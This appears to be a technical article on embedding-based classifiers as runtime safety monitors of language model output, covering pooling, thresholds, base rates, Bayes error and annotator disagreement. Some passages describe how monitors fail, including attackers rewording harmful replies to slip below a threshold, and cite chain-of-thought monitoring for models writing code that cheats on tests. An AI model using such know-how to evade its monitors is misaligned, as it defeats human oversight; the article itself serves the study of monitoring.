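# Reliability of embedding-based classifiers as runtime monitors of language model output

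## How an embedding classifier monitors a language model

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests and avoid false statements, but the training sometimes fails. Some operators therefore run a second system, called a runtime monitor, which scores the output as the model produces it and can raise an alarm or stop the reply. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, use the same term for a binary classifier that filters out the unsafe predictions of another network, in their case an image classifier.

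One way to monitor text at runtime with little compute is to classify sentence embeddings. An encoder, a neural network separate from the monitored model, turns each sentence or passage into a fixed-length vector called an embedding. A small classifier trained on labelled examples then decides from the vector whether the text is a problem. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier of this type that the Singapore government has deployed. The classifier can screen both the user's prompts and the chatbot's replies.

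Much of the published evidence on embedding classifiers concerns prompts, which are easier to classify in one respect. As *Predict, Don't React* (2026) points out, a monitor can read the whole prompt, but it must classify a streamed reply from the part generated so far.

### One pass of the monitor

An operator who monitors a chatbot's reply as it is being generated has to choose how much text to collect before each check. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the documentation for one widely available toolkit, lists a default window of 200 tokens, with 50 tokens carried over from the previous window so that the monitor can check a sentence that crosses the boundary as a whole. By default, the user sees each window before the check runs. An operator can run the check first, but this delays the reply.

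*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the model's output at the ends of sentences instead. A buffer holds back the newest sentence while the monitor checks it and the model writes the next one, so the user should notice little delay after the first sentence. The monitor is a fine-tuned language model, but an embedding classifier could use the same buffer.

Each window then goes to the encoder, which splits it into tokens and computes one vector per token, $\mathbf{h}_1, \dots, \mathbf{h}_n$, each of which reflects the surrounding words as well as the token itself. A classifier of fixed size needs a single vector, whatever the length of the text, and the step that produces one is pooling. The usual choice is the average:

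$$\mathbf{e} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{h}_i$$

Alternatives are to take the largest value in each coordinate, or to keep only the vector of a special marker token at the start of the text. Many systems afterwards rescale $\mathbf{e}$ to length 1, so that only its direction matters. The standard measure of closeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

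$$\text{sim}(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The current type of sentence encoder dates to *Sentence-BERT*, in which Reimers and Gurevych (2019) fine-tuned the language encoder BERT on pairs of sentences so that similar meanings would yield nearby vectors. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences then took about 5 seconds instead of about 65 hours, because the encoder processed each sentence once rather than once for every pair.

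The classifier turns the embedding into a score. The simplest common choice is logistic regression:

$$p(\text{problematic}\mid\mathbf{e}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}+b)\big)}$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight for each coordinate of the embedding and $b$ is an offset. Training picks the values that give high scores to the labelled problematic texts and low scores to the acceptable ones. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) uses an encoder with 384 coordinates, so its logistic regression has 385 adjustable numbers. Logistic regression divides the space of embeddings with one flat boundary. If no flat boundary separates the problematic texts from the acceptable ones, the developer has to try a different encoder or a more flexible classifier (Ahmed and colleagues also tested boosted decision trees, among others).

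The monitor raises an alarm when the score $p$ is at least a threshold $\tau$, which need not be 0.5. A lower threshold catches more problematic text but also flags more acceptable text. Ahmed and colleagues chose 0.25 using validation data, then found that they needed a threshold of 0.03 for one family of disguised attack prompts. At any threshold, a trained classifier may not perform as well as the best possible classifier given the same vector.

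After an alarm, the system can halt generation, pass the case to a stronger verifier or call in a human reviewer (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*). NVIDIA's toolkit halts generation and ends the stream with an error message. A system can also regenerate text. In *C-SafeGen* (2026), a guardrail model checks the text each time the language model completes a claim, and the algorithm backtracks and samples again with a probability that depends on the verdict. If there is no alarm, the reply continues to the next window and is checked again. Under the rule that Schirmer and colleagues study, a single score on the wrong side of the threshold flags the whole reply.

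### Three designs that share a name

Papers apply the phrase "embedding-based" to monitors that work quite differently, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

The monitor described so far is an embedding classifier, a trained classifier on top of a separate encoder. For LionGuard 2, Tan and colleagues leave a commercial OpenAI encoder unchanged and train a small network of 0.85 million parameters on its 3,072-coordinate embeddings. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024) first fine-tunes the encoder on prompts labeled safe or unsafe, then trains the classifier.

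A similarity score involves no training on labels. The system embeds two texts, computes their cosine similarity and compares it with a fixed threshold. The second text might be a source document, a reference answer or an earlier version of an instruction. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, collected thresholds that ship with popular software. LlamaIndex accepts an answer as correct at 0.8, and LangChain treats a document as redundant at 0.95. He also audited a production system meant to detect when a rewrite changed the meaning of an instruction, which flagged rewrites whose similarity to the original fell below 0.60. The pair "withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" scored 0.96, so the system did not flag it. His test sets are small and come from a single project, but the example shows that instructions with opposite meanings can score high when they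 share most of their words.

A hidden-state probe needs no separate encoder. It is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's hidden states, the internal vectors the model computes for every token at every layer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) take the states from one middle layer. Their simplest probe multiplies each token's vector by a learned weight vector and averages the results, which is the logistic regression above with hidden states in place of $\mathbf{h}_i$. They tested probes only on prompts. *AERIC* (2026) applies a probe to replies, reading the hidden states as the model generates each token, without running the model a second time.

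Logistic regression and plain similarity scoring use nearly the same formula, which may be why the two designs get mixed up. For embeddings of length 1, logistic regression is a kind of cosine similarity between the text and a direction learned from the training labels. A plain similarity score compares the text with another text instead, so labels don't affect which differences count.

Published papers use "embedding-based" for different methods. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, draw conclusions about "embedding-based safety classifiers", but their vectors are hidden states of Qwen language models, so their results bear more directly on probes than on classifiers like LionGuard 2. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) uses "embedding-based detection" mainly for similarity scores. These methods can perform very differently. On one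 test set of 5,000 examples, *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports an AUC (a measure of ranking, explained below, on which 0.5 is chance) of 0.41 for cosine similarity and 0.86 for the best hidden-state probe. Because the similarity score is untrained and the probe is a trained network, this comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from the hidden states and how much from the training.

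### Why operators want one

The usual alternative is to have another language model read the output. That works, but it requires running a second large network on all the traffic. Ahmed and colleagues report 37.6 milliseconds per prompt for their whole pipeline, compared with 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier that Meta built from a language model. Their encoder has 33 million parameters, while guard models often have several billion.

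Nearly all of the remaining computation is in the encoder. On a single CPU, Tan and colleagues measured about 250 tokens per second for the encoder and about 15,000 for the classifier. They also report an overall rate of about 300, but if the two steps run one after the other, the overall rate cannot exceed the encoder's, so 250 is the safer figure. Retraining is also fast. In a pilot test, their classifier took 60 seconds to train on a CPU, while fine-tuning a Llama Guard model with 8 billion parameters took 16 hours on a data-centre GPU. An operator who discovers a new kind of bad output can label some examples and have a new monitor the same day.

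Hidden-state probes need even less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) puts the computation for a linear probe reading all 46 layers of a model at roughly 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, several orders of magnitude below even a small external classifier. The case for an embedding classifier over a probe therefore has to be that it works without access to the model's internals. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) notes that a probe is tied to the internals of one model and cannot protect a closed model that customers reach only through an interface. An embedding classifier needs only the text, so one copy can monitor several models from different companies.

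LionGuard 2 still depends on an OpenAI encoder, and Tan and colleagues warn that an update to it may force them to retrain and retest the classifier. An encoder that runs locally avoids this and keeps users' text from going to a third party.

### What counts as problematic

The description so far leaves open what the alarm should detect. Schirmer and colleagues apply the same statistical method to toxic language, compliance with malicious requests and factual errors. These tasks differ greatly in difficulty for a classifier that receives only an embedding.

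Toxic language often shows in the words themselves, but someone still has to decide what counts as toxic. LionGuard 2 has six categories of harm, with levels of severity within them. Hate speech, for instance, ranks above a merely discriminatory statement. The training labels came from three language models that Tan and colleagues chose because they agreed best with six human annotators. The classifier learns the definition of harm reflected in those labels, so a user with a different idea of what is offensive will count its errors differently.

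Harmful assistance is harder to detect because it can't be identified by topic alone. Kramár and colleagues studied cyberattacks, where a malicious request can look much like an ordinary request from someone defending a network. An embedding that mostly encodes the topic of exploiting software places the two requests close together.

Factual errors are even harder to detect. A false date makes a sentence wrong without making it look unusual, and a classifier with a few hundred weights cannot store the facts needed to identify the error. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) compared language models' descriptions of researchers with reference biographies. The average similarity to the reference was 0.88 when the model recognised the person and 0.80 when it did not but answered anyway. The two groups overlapped so heavily that no threshold could separate them, because an invented biography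 of a computer scientist is still about computer science. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) found the same problem with false answers that sound plausible, although GPT-4, acting as a judge, could detect them with a false alarm rate of 7%. Both papers found these failures in similarity scores, and a trained classifier may do better, but it starts from the same kind of vector.

The label can also be narrower than "false", such as "not supported by a source document". The monitor then at least has a second text to compare with the reply.

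### Counting the errors

Two rates describe a monitor's performance at a given threshold. The detection rate, also called the true positive rate, recall or power, is the share of problematic texts that the monitor flags. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of acceptable texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but cannot reduce either, so each is hard to interpret without the other.

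Researchers often instead report the AUC, which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic text scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5, so the 0.41 for cosine similarity above means the score ranked the examples slightly backwards. Dang and colleagues object that a high AUC suggests a good threshold exists but doesn't ensure that anyone can find it, and a deployed monitor has to run at one fixed threshold. The AUC also gives weight to thresholds that no operator would tolerate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work in which monitors that ranked well failed to give useful first alerts when the false alarm rate had to be low.

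How low it has to be depends on the base rate, the share of all texts that are problematic. Take a monitor with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and suppose that 1 reply in 1,000 is problematic. That base rate is an assumption that keeps the numbers round, not a measurement. For 100,000 replies the counts are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic | 95 | 5 | 100 |
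| Acceptable | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Of 5,090 alarms, 95 are right, which is 1.9%. In general, with detection rate $d$, false alarm rate $f$ and base rate $\pi$,

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

When problems are rare, this fraction depends mostly on $f$. Raising detection from 95% to 100% would add five true alarms and leave the share of correct alarms just under 2%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* calibrates its classifiers to that level, allowing them to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary chatbot conversations. Yu and colleagues report a rate of 7.41% for SentGuard, which would mean about 7,400 false alarms in the example. The rate may be lower on everyday traffic, because safety benchmarks often include harmless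 texts that look suspicious.

Balanced test sets, which Sahoo and colleagues and Ahmed and colleagues both used, can hide all this. If half of the texts are problematic, 95% of the example monitor's alarms are correct, even though the classifier and its two error rates are unchanged.

Whether a precision of 1.9% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system ends the reply, 4,995 users lose a good answer to stop 95 bad ones. If it sends the reply to a stronger checker, that checker receives about 5% of the traffic instead of all of it, which may be worthwhile. Kramár and colleagues built a similar cascade, in which a language model judged only the 8% of cases where the probe was unsure. The pair made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars were wide. In the example above, the second checker never receives the five problematic replies that raised no alarm,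 so the pair can detect at most 95% of problematic replies.

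## The Bayes-optimal classifier as a benchmark

An embedding classifier that catches 80% of harmful replies could be poor or the best possible for its task, because some tasks have more unavoidable error than others. The usual benchmark is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest expected loss of any decision rule that receives the same input, for a given distribution of texts. Nobody can build it exactly for real text because the probabilities it requires are unknown, but its behaviour is easy to derive, and researchers can sometimes estimate its error.

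### The rule and its error

Let $x$ stand for whatever the monitor receives, either a whole text or only its embedding. Let $Y$ be 1 if the text is problematic and 0 if it is acceptable. The posterior probability of a problem is

$$\eta(x) = P(Y=1\mid x)$$

If $\eta(x)=0.3$, then 30% of the texts that produce this input are problematic. A monitor that flags the input is wrong with probability $1-\eta(x)$, and a monitor that lets it through is wrong with probability $\eta(x)$. When both kinds of error cost the same, the best rule is to flag whenever $\eta(x)$ is at least one half. The error that remains is the Bayes error:

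$$E^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\eta(x),\,1-\eta(x)\}\big]$$

The two kinds of error rarely cost the same. Suppose a missed problem costs $c_M$ and a false alarm costs $c_F$. Flagging then has an expected cost of $(1-\eta(x))\,c_F$, and letting the text through has an expected cost of $\eta(x)\,c_M$, so the optimal rule flags when

$$\eta(x) \ge \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}$$

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should flag any text with at least a 1 in 101 chance of being problematic.

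Bayes' theorem puts the same rule in another form. Write $p_1(x)$ and $p_0(x)$ for the probability densities of the input among problematic and acceptable texts, and $\pi$ for the base rate. The monitor should flag when

$$\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} \ge \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{c_F}{c_M}$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical the input is of problematic texts than of acceptable ones. The right side contains only the base rate and the costs. If either changes, the threshold has to move, but the ideal classifier still ranks texts in the same order.

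### A worked example

Suppose a monitor gives each text a single score. The scores of acceptable texts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and those of problematic texts follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then $2x-2$, and the optimal threshold on the score is

$$x^* = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{c_F}{c_M}\right)$$

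The table works this out for three situations.

| Base rate | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Optimal threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 4.45 | 0.7% | 0.0004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2.15 | 44.0% | 1.6% |

If misses and false alarms count equally and half the texts are problematic, the optimal threshold lies halfway between the two means and the Bayes error is 15.9%. If only 1 in 1,000 texts is problematic, 100,000 replies contain 100 problematic ones, and the optimal monitor catches fewer than one of them on average. A lower threshold would catch more, but the added false alarms would outnumber the added catches. The optimal monitor makes about 99.7 errors on average, barely fewer than the 100 made by a monitor that never raises an alarm.

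The last row is closer to what an operator would want. The monitor catches 44 of the 100 problematic replies and raises about 1,570 false alarms. If each miss counts as 100 false alarms, its errors are equivalent to about 7,200 false alarms, compared with 10,000 for having no monitor. An operator who kept the threshold of 1 from the balanced case would catch 84 problems, but the errors would be equivalent to about 17,400 false alarms, which is worse than having no monitor. That threshold is optimal at this base rate only if a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

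The AUC is 0.92 in all three rows, but the detection rate ranges from 0.7% to 84.1%. Calling a monitor "optimal" therefore means little without stating the base rate and the relative weight given to false alarms and misses. A classifier that is close to optimal on a balanced test set may be far from optimal in deployment if the operator keeps the same threshold.

Correcting for the base rate is simple in principle. In this example the posterior probability has the form of the logistic regression described earlier, with a weight of 2 and an offset of $-2+\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$. The base rate affects only the offset, so a developer who trained on balanced data can add $\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$ to the offset, which is about −6.9 for a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Without this correction, a text that the classifier scores at 0.9, correctly for balanced data, has only about a 0.9% chance of being problematic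 in the deployed traffic. The correction assumes that deployment changes how often problems occur but not what they look like.

### A ceiling on balanced accuracy

Researchers often use balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of acceptable texts that the monitor lets through. It does not depend on the base rate, and it has a simple upper limit. Let $P_1$ and $P_0$ be the distributions of the input for problematic and acceptable texts. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one set of inputs:

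$$\text{TV}(P_0,P_1) = \sup_A \,\big|P_1(A)-P_0(A)\big|$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. For any monitor, let $A$ be the set of inputs that it flags. Its detection rate is $P_1(A)$ and its false alarm rate is $P_0(A)$, so

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac12\big[P_1(A) + 1 - P_0(A)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big[P_1(A)-P_0(A)\big] \le \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\text{TV}(P_0,P_1)$$

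A monitor that flags exactly the inputs with $p_1(x)>p_0(x)$ reaches the limit. A randomised monitor can't exceed it, because it is a mixture of deterministic monitors and its balanced accuracy is the average of theirs. In the worked example, the distance is 0.683 and the limit is 84.1%, which a threshold of 1 achieves.

Xu (2026) applies this limit to safety monitors in *The Oversight Gap* and notes that the inequality is classical. It holds for every function of the input, so a much larger model that receives the same input has the same limit. A monitor's balanced accuracy also gives a lower bound on the total variation distance. If a monitor reaches 95%, the distance is at least 0.90. A score of 60% reveals very little about the distance, since a better monitor might exist.

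### Optimal monitors can still fail

An optimal monitor can still perform poorly. If problematic and acceptable texts produce the same distribution of inputs, the ceiling is 50%, and a monitor that guesses at random is optimal. A perfect monitor is possible only when the two distributions do not overlap.

Nor does optimality protect against an attacker, because it refers to an average over a fixed distribution. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme construction. Whatever the distribution of texts, some finite list of texts covers all but a tiny share of the probability. A guard that passes only the permitted texts on the list never lets a forbidden text through, and it almost never blocks a permitted one that comes from the same distribution. Someone who deliberately picks permitted texts from outside the list, however, can make it fail every time.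 (The paper's impossibility theorem, which belongs with the formal proofs later on, sets no minimum on average error.)

Ordinary monitors have the same weakness in a milder form. If an attacker in the worked example rewords problematic replies so that their mean score falls from 2 to 1, detection at a threshold of 1 drops from 84% to 50%. Even if the operator then moves the threshold to its new optimum of 0.5, the error with balanced classes is 30.9%, nearly twice the original error.

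An operator may also be unable to reach the optimum. Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, distinguish difficulty inherent in the distribution from difficulty caused by having too few samples. They warn that a model trained on a limited sample may be very unlikely to achieve the Bayes error, even when that error is known. The form of the classifier can also prevent it from reaching the optimum. If the embeddings of both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, meaning that the two classes have the same shape and spread, the optimal boundary is flat and logistic regression can learn it. If the covariances differ, the optimal boundary is generally curved, and logistic regression cannot reproduce it however much training data is available.

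### Ambiguous labels

Part of the Bayes error in safety tasks comes from people disagreeing about what is unsafe, so it depends on the labelling procedure as well as on the text. Suppose 30% of annotators would call a certain reply offensive, and its test label comes from one annotator picked at random. The best guess is "acceptable", and it is wrong 30% of the time, however good the classifier is. If the label is instead the majority vote of five randomly picked annotators, it is "offensive" only about 16% of the time, and the unavoidable error on this reply falls accordingly.

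Disagreement of this size is common near the boundary of a policy. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, annotators judged whether a response broke a stated rule. Individual annotators matched the benchmark's model-generated label 72.6% of the time. The majority of ten annotators matched it 82.7% of the time, counting ties as mismatches. Because the developers built these responses to be hard cases, the figures do not show how often people disagree on everyday traffic. Some of the mismatches may also be mistakes by the language model rather than real ambiguity.

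Some disagreement between annotators can be resolved. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examined examples on which language models acting as annotators disagreed and distinguished several causes. Some annotators had misapplied the task, for instance by marking a safe response as unsafe because the prompt was unsafe. Better instructions could fix this. In other cases the policy did not cover the situation, such as a response that refuses to give an answer but explains how to search for it. A more detailed policy could fix these cases. A third cause was a difference in values, for example over whether informational answers about sex are acceptable. An operator can choose one side, but users who disagree will still consider some of the labels wrong.

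In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) estimated how much of a classifier's error on offensive language comes from disagreement among annotators. The dataset has 10,753 texts with five annotators each. A publicly available classifier that had not been trained on it was wrong 33.2% of the time. Inoshita's most cautious estimate of the irreducible error was 13.7%, or about two fifths of the total. Two other estimators put the share above 60%. The classifier could clearly improve, but by any of these estimates, no classifier could reach an error of 5% against individual annotators.

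### Estimating the Bayes error

The true posterior probabilities are unknown, so every estimate of the Bayes error needs a substitute for them. Theisen and colleagues approximated the real data with a distribution whose posterior probabilities they could calculate. To do this, they trained a normalizing flow, a neural network that transforms normal distributions into an approximation of the data through invertible steps. They proved that invertible steps leave the Bayes error unchanged, so they could compute the approximation's exact Bayes error from the original normal distributions.

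The method's accuracy depends on how closely the copy matches the real data. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the computed Bayes error was 2.46%, although an existing classifier had an error of only 0.3%. No classifier can beat the true Bayes error on average, so the copy must have been harder to classify than the real images. The experiments covered only images, and the invariance result would not help with embeddings, because an encoder can lose information by mapping different texts to the same vector, or nearly the same one.

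A year later, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, proposed a method that needs no model and not even the texts. It uses soft labels, which give the probability that each example is positive. For soft labels $c_1,\dots,c_n$ the estimate is

$$\hat{E}^* = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\{c_i,\,1-c_i\}$$

In practice the soft label is usually the share of annotators who said yes, and with few annotators this makes the estimate of the optimal error too low. If the true share for a text is 30%, three annotators will often agree by chance, and the average estimate for that text is 21%. With one annotator per text, the estimate is always zero. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that the estimate is never too high on average when the annotators'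 votes follow the true probabilities. It also shows that the bias shrinks quickly when most cases are clear. For 10,000 images with about 50 labels each, the bias is at most 0.28 percentage points, compared with a limit of 56 under earlier theory.

The estimated Bayes error can instead be too high if the soft labels and the original labels describe different versions of the data. For CIFAR-10, people gave soft labels after looking at shrunken images, whereas the original labels effectively described the full-size ones. The shrunken images were harder to recognise, and the resulting estimate exceeded the 0.05% error of a real classifier on a two-class version of the task. Ushio and colleagues warn of similar distortions when soft labels come from subjective human confidence or from language models, both common sources of safety labels.

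Ushio and colleagues show that the formula can give the wrong Bayes error when the monitor's own scores are used as the soft labels, even if those scores are well calibrated, meaning that 70% of the texts scored at 0.7 are problematic. For example, if two classes are of equal size and never overlap, a classifier that scores everything at 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but the formula gives 50% when the true Bayes error is zero. For a calibrated monitor with a threshold of 0.5, the formula returns the monitor's own error rate, which doesn't indicate whether a better monitor is possible. Ushio and colleagues also show that recalibrating the soft labels with isotonic regression gives a consistent estimate of the Bayes error if the labels at least rank the examples correctly.

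Estimates of irreducible error can still vary widely with the estimator. In Inoshita's study of a classifier of emotions in text, the estimated irreducible share of the error ranged from 38% to 103%. A share above 100% is impossible, because it would mean the classifier had beaten the best possible one. Inoshita therefore claims only that at least about a third of the error is irreducible.

These soft-label estimates describe the lowest error achievable from the whole text. The lowest error achievable from an embedding of the text is the same or higher. If an estimate from annotators is sound, it is a lower bound on the error of an embedding classifier scored against the same labels, but the Bayes error given only the embedding could be well above it.

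### Splitting up a monitor's shortfall

Knowing that a monitor falls short of 100% doesn't tell a developer what to fix. Xu divides the shortfall in balanced accuracy into three parts. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of monitors that the developer could build with the available form and background knowledge, and let $\text{TV}_{\mathcal{H}}$ be the largest difference $P_1(A)-P_0(A)$ that any of them can achieve. Then

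$$1-\text{BA} = \underbrace{\tfrac12(1-\text{TV})}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12(\text{TV}-\text{TV}_{\mathcal{H}})}_{\text{knowledge}} + \underbrace{\big(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\text{TV}_{\mathcal{H}}-\text{BA}\big)}_{\text{utilisation}}$$

The irreducible part is the error that remains for any monitor with this input. The knowledge part is the added error that arises because monitors in $\mathcal{H}$ cannot express some of the signal in the input. The utilisation part is the difference in error between the actual monitor and the best one in $\mathcal{H}$.

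Xu tested the split on an artificial task with a known total variation distance. An assistant that serves several customers states a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the monitor has to judge whether the detail belongs to the user or leaked from another customer. At a distance of 0, the user's value and the leaked value come from the same small pool and a coin flip decides which is which, so no monitor can do better than chance. At a distance of 1, a leaked value always has the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program that checked each value against a list scored 100%.

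Nine language models, prompted to act as monitors, averaged 60.9% at that point, and the best reached 70%. Xu then added an instruction to check whether the stated value was the right kind for the field. Across the seven models tested with this instruction, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap to 100%. At a distance of 0 the instruction made no difference, as the theory requires. Most of the shortfall was therefore due to utilisation, since the models could detect the mismatch once told what to look for. Xu does not explain the remaining 16 points.

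In a control experiment, the leaked value was always one particular member of the correct pool, which the experimenter had chosen in advance. The total variation distance was again 1, but only someone who knew the choice could use the signal. The models averaged 49.8%, and the whole shortfall came from not knowing the choice.

The evidence is narrow. It comes from one author and an artificial task, and the models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are no longer current. Xu also reports that in an earlier version of the test, the leaked value was the larger or later one in most of the comparable pairs. Two language-model judges did not detect this bias, and correcting it overturned three of the original findings.

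The monitors were also prompted language models, whereas an embedding classifier takes no instructions, so the 61% has no direct counterpart for it. The split still applies, but for an embedding classifier the knowledge part divides further, because the encoder can lose information and a flat boundary can fail to use what remains. In an invented example, the total variation distance is 0.96 for the texts and 0.80 for their embeddings, the best flat boundary achieves a difference of 0.70, and the trained logistic regression has a balanced accuracy of 82%.

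| Source of the shortfall | Xu's term | Points | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text does not settle the label | Irreducible | 2 | More context or clearer labelling rules |
| The encoder loses information | Knowledge | 8 | A different encoder |
| The boundary has to be flat | Knowledge | 5 | A more flexible classifier |
| Training did not find the best flat boundary | Utilisation | 3 | More or better labelled data |

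More training data could recover at most 3 of the 18 missing points here. If the developer cannot change the encoder, the 8 points lost to it are also irreducible, and the ceiling falls from 98% to 90%.

Nobody knows these distances outside an artificial task, but comparisons can narrow them down. If a language model scores 95% on the same texts, then at most 5 of the 18 points are irreducible given the text, and at least 13 come from the encoder or the classifier. Likewise, similarity scores missed the plausible false answers mentioned earlier but GPT-4 caught them, so the embedding method's failure there does not mean that the text lacked the signal.

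### How close is close enough?

Xu's split compares accuracies. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, compare the probabilities that a monitor assigns with those of an ideal one. They study monitors that read a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final output, and predict whether the output will have some property, such as code that cheats on a test. Let $x$ be the prompt, $z$ the reasoning and $o$ the output. The Bayes-optimal monitor averages over all the outputs that could follow:

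$$m^*(Y\mid x,z) = \sum_{o} P(o\mid x,z)\; g(Y\mid x,o)$$

Here $P(o\mid x,z)$ is the model's true probability of producing each output, and $g$ gives the true probability that an output has the property. Judging an unfinished reply is a similar problem, because the monitor must also account for text the model has not yet written.

A real monitor $m$ has only approximations of $P$ and $g$. Anwar and colleagues measure its distance from the ideal with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

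$$\text{KL}(m^*\,\Vert\,m) = \sum_{y} m^*(y)\,\ln\frac{m^*(y)}{m(y)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions agree. If $\varepsilon$ is its average over all inputs, the gap in accuracy satisfies

$$\text{Acc}(m^*) - \text{Acc}(m) \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

The proof for two classes is short. A monitor loses accuracy on an input only when its probability lies on the other side of one half from the true probability $\eta$. The loss is then $2\,|\eta-\tfrac12|$, which is at most twice the difference between the two probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, that difference is at most $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$, so the loss is at most $\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$. Averaging over inputs preserves the bound because the square root is concave. The argument doesn't depend on chains of thought, so it also applies when comparing an embedding classifier with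 the Bayes-optimal rule for the same embedding.

Anwar and colleagues also show that $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of two errors. The information gap is the error in predicting what the model will output, and the elicitation error is the error in judging an output once it is known. They expect the elicitation error to be larger for current language models, which fits Xu's finding that adding one instruction made such a difference. An embedding classifier trained directly on labels does not predict the output and judge it in separate steps, so only its total error is meaningful.

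The bound is a weak guarantee. Even with a divergence of 0.02 nats, the monitor could be $\sqrt{0.04}=0.2$, or 20 percentage points, less accurate than the ideal. This happens, for example, when every text has a 60% chance of being problematic and the monitor puts the chance just under 50%. The divergence is then about 0.02 nats. The ideal monitor flags every text and is right 60% of the time, while the real one flags none and is right 40% of the time.

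The worst case arises only when the task is close to a coin toss. *Classification Error Bound for Low Bayes Error Conditions in Machine Learning* (Yang, Eminyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a formula that gives the tightest possible limit on the gap. With no other information, that limit is still 19.9 points at 0.02 nats. If the Bayes error is known to be at most 1%, the limit falls to about 5 points, but this still allows a monitor to have an error of 6% where 1% was possible, which is not close to optimal.

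An operator cannot easily measure the divergence either. During training, the operator sees the log loss, which is the average of $-\ln$ of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. As Yang and colleagues note, this equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the true distribution, here the uncertainty that remains about the label once the input is known. That entropy is as hard to determine as the Bayes error. A low log loss limits the divergence, but it is easy to achieve when problems are rare. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a monitor that ignores the text and gives every reply a 0.1% probability of being a problem has a log loss of only 0.008 nats. Its divergence is therefore at most 0.008 nats, even though it never detects anything.

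## What a sentence embedding keeps and what it loses

An embedding classifier can use only what the encoder preserved, so the Bayes error is at least as high given the vector as given the text. It is hard to establish how much higher it is in practice, because most encoder tests measure how cosine similarity ranks pairs of sentences rather than what a trained classifier could learn from the vectors.

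### Encoding cannot lower the Bayes error

Suppose a developer has a classifier $g$ that works on embeddings from an encoder $f$. Anyone who has the text can use the same classifier by encoding the text first. The possible classifiers for texts therefore include every possible classifier for embeddings, and the best of the larger set cannot be worse than the best of the smaller one:

$$E^*_{\text{text}} = \min_h P\big(h(X)\neq Y\big) \;\le\; \min_g P\big(g(f(X))\neq Y\big) = E^*_{\text{embedding}}$$

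This holds for every encoder, and also when misses and false alarms are weighted differently. Even a large encoder trained on a great deal of text cannot give the Bayes-optimal classifier more than the text itself does, because that classifier already uses the true probabilities. The encoder's training can still greatly help a real classifier with a few hundred weights.

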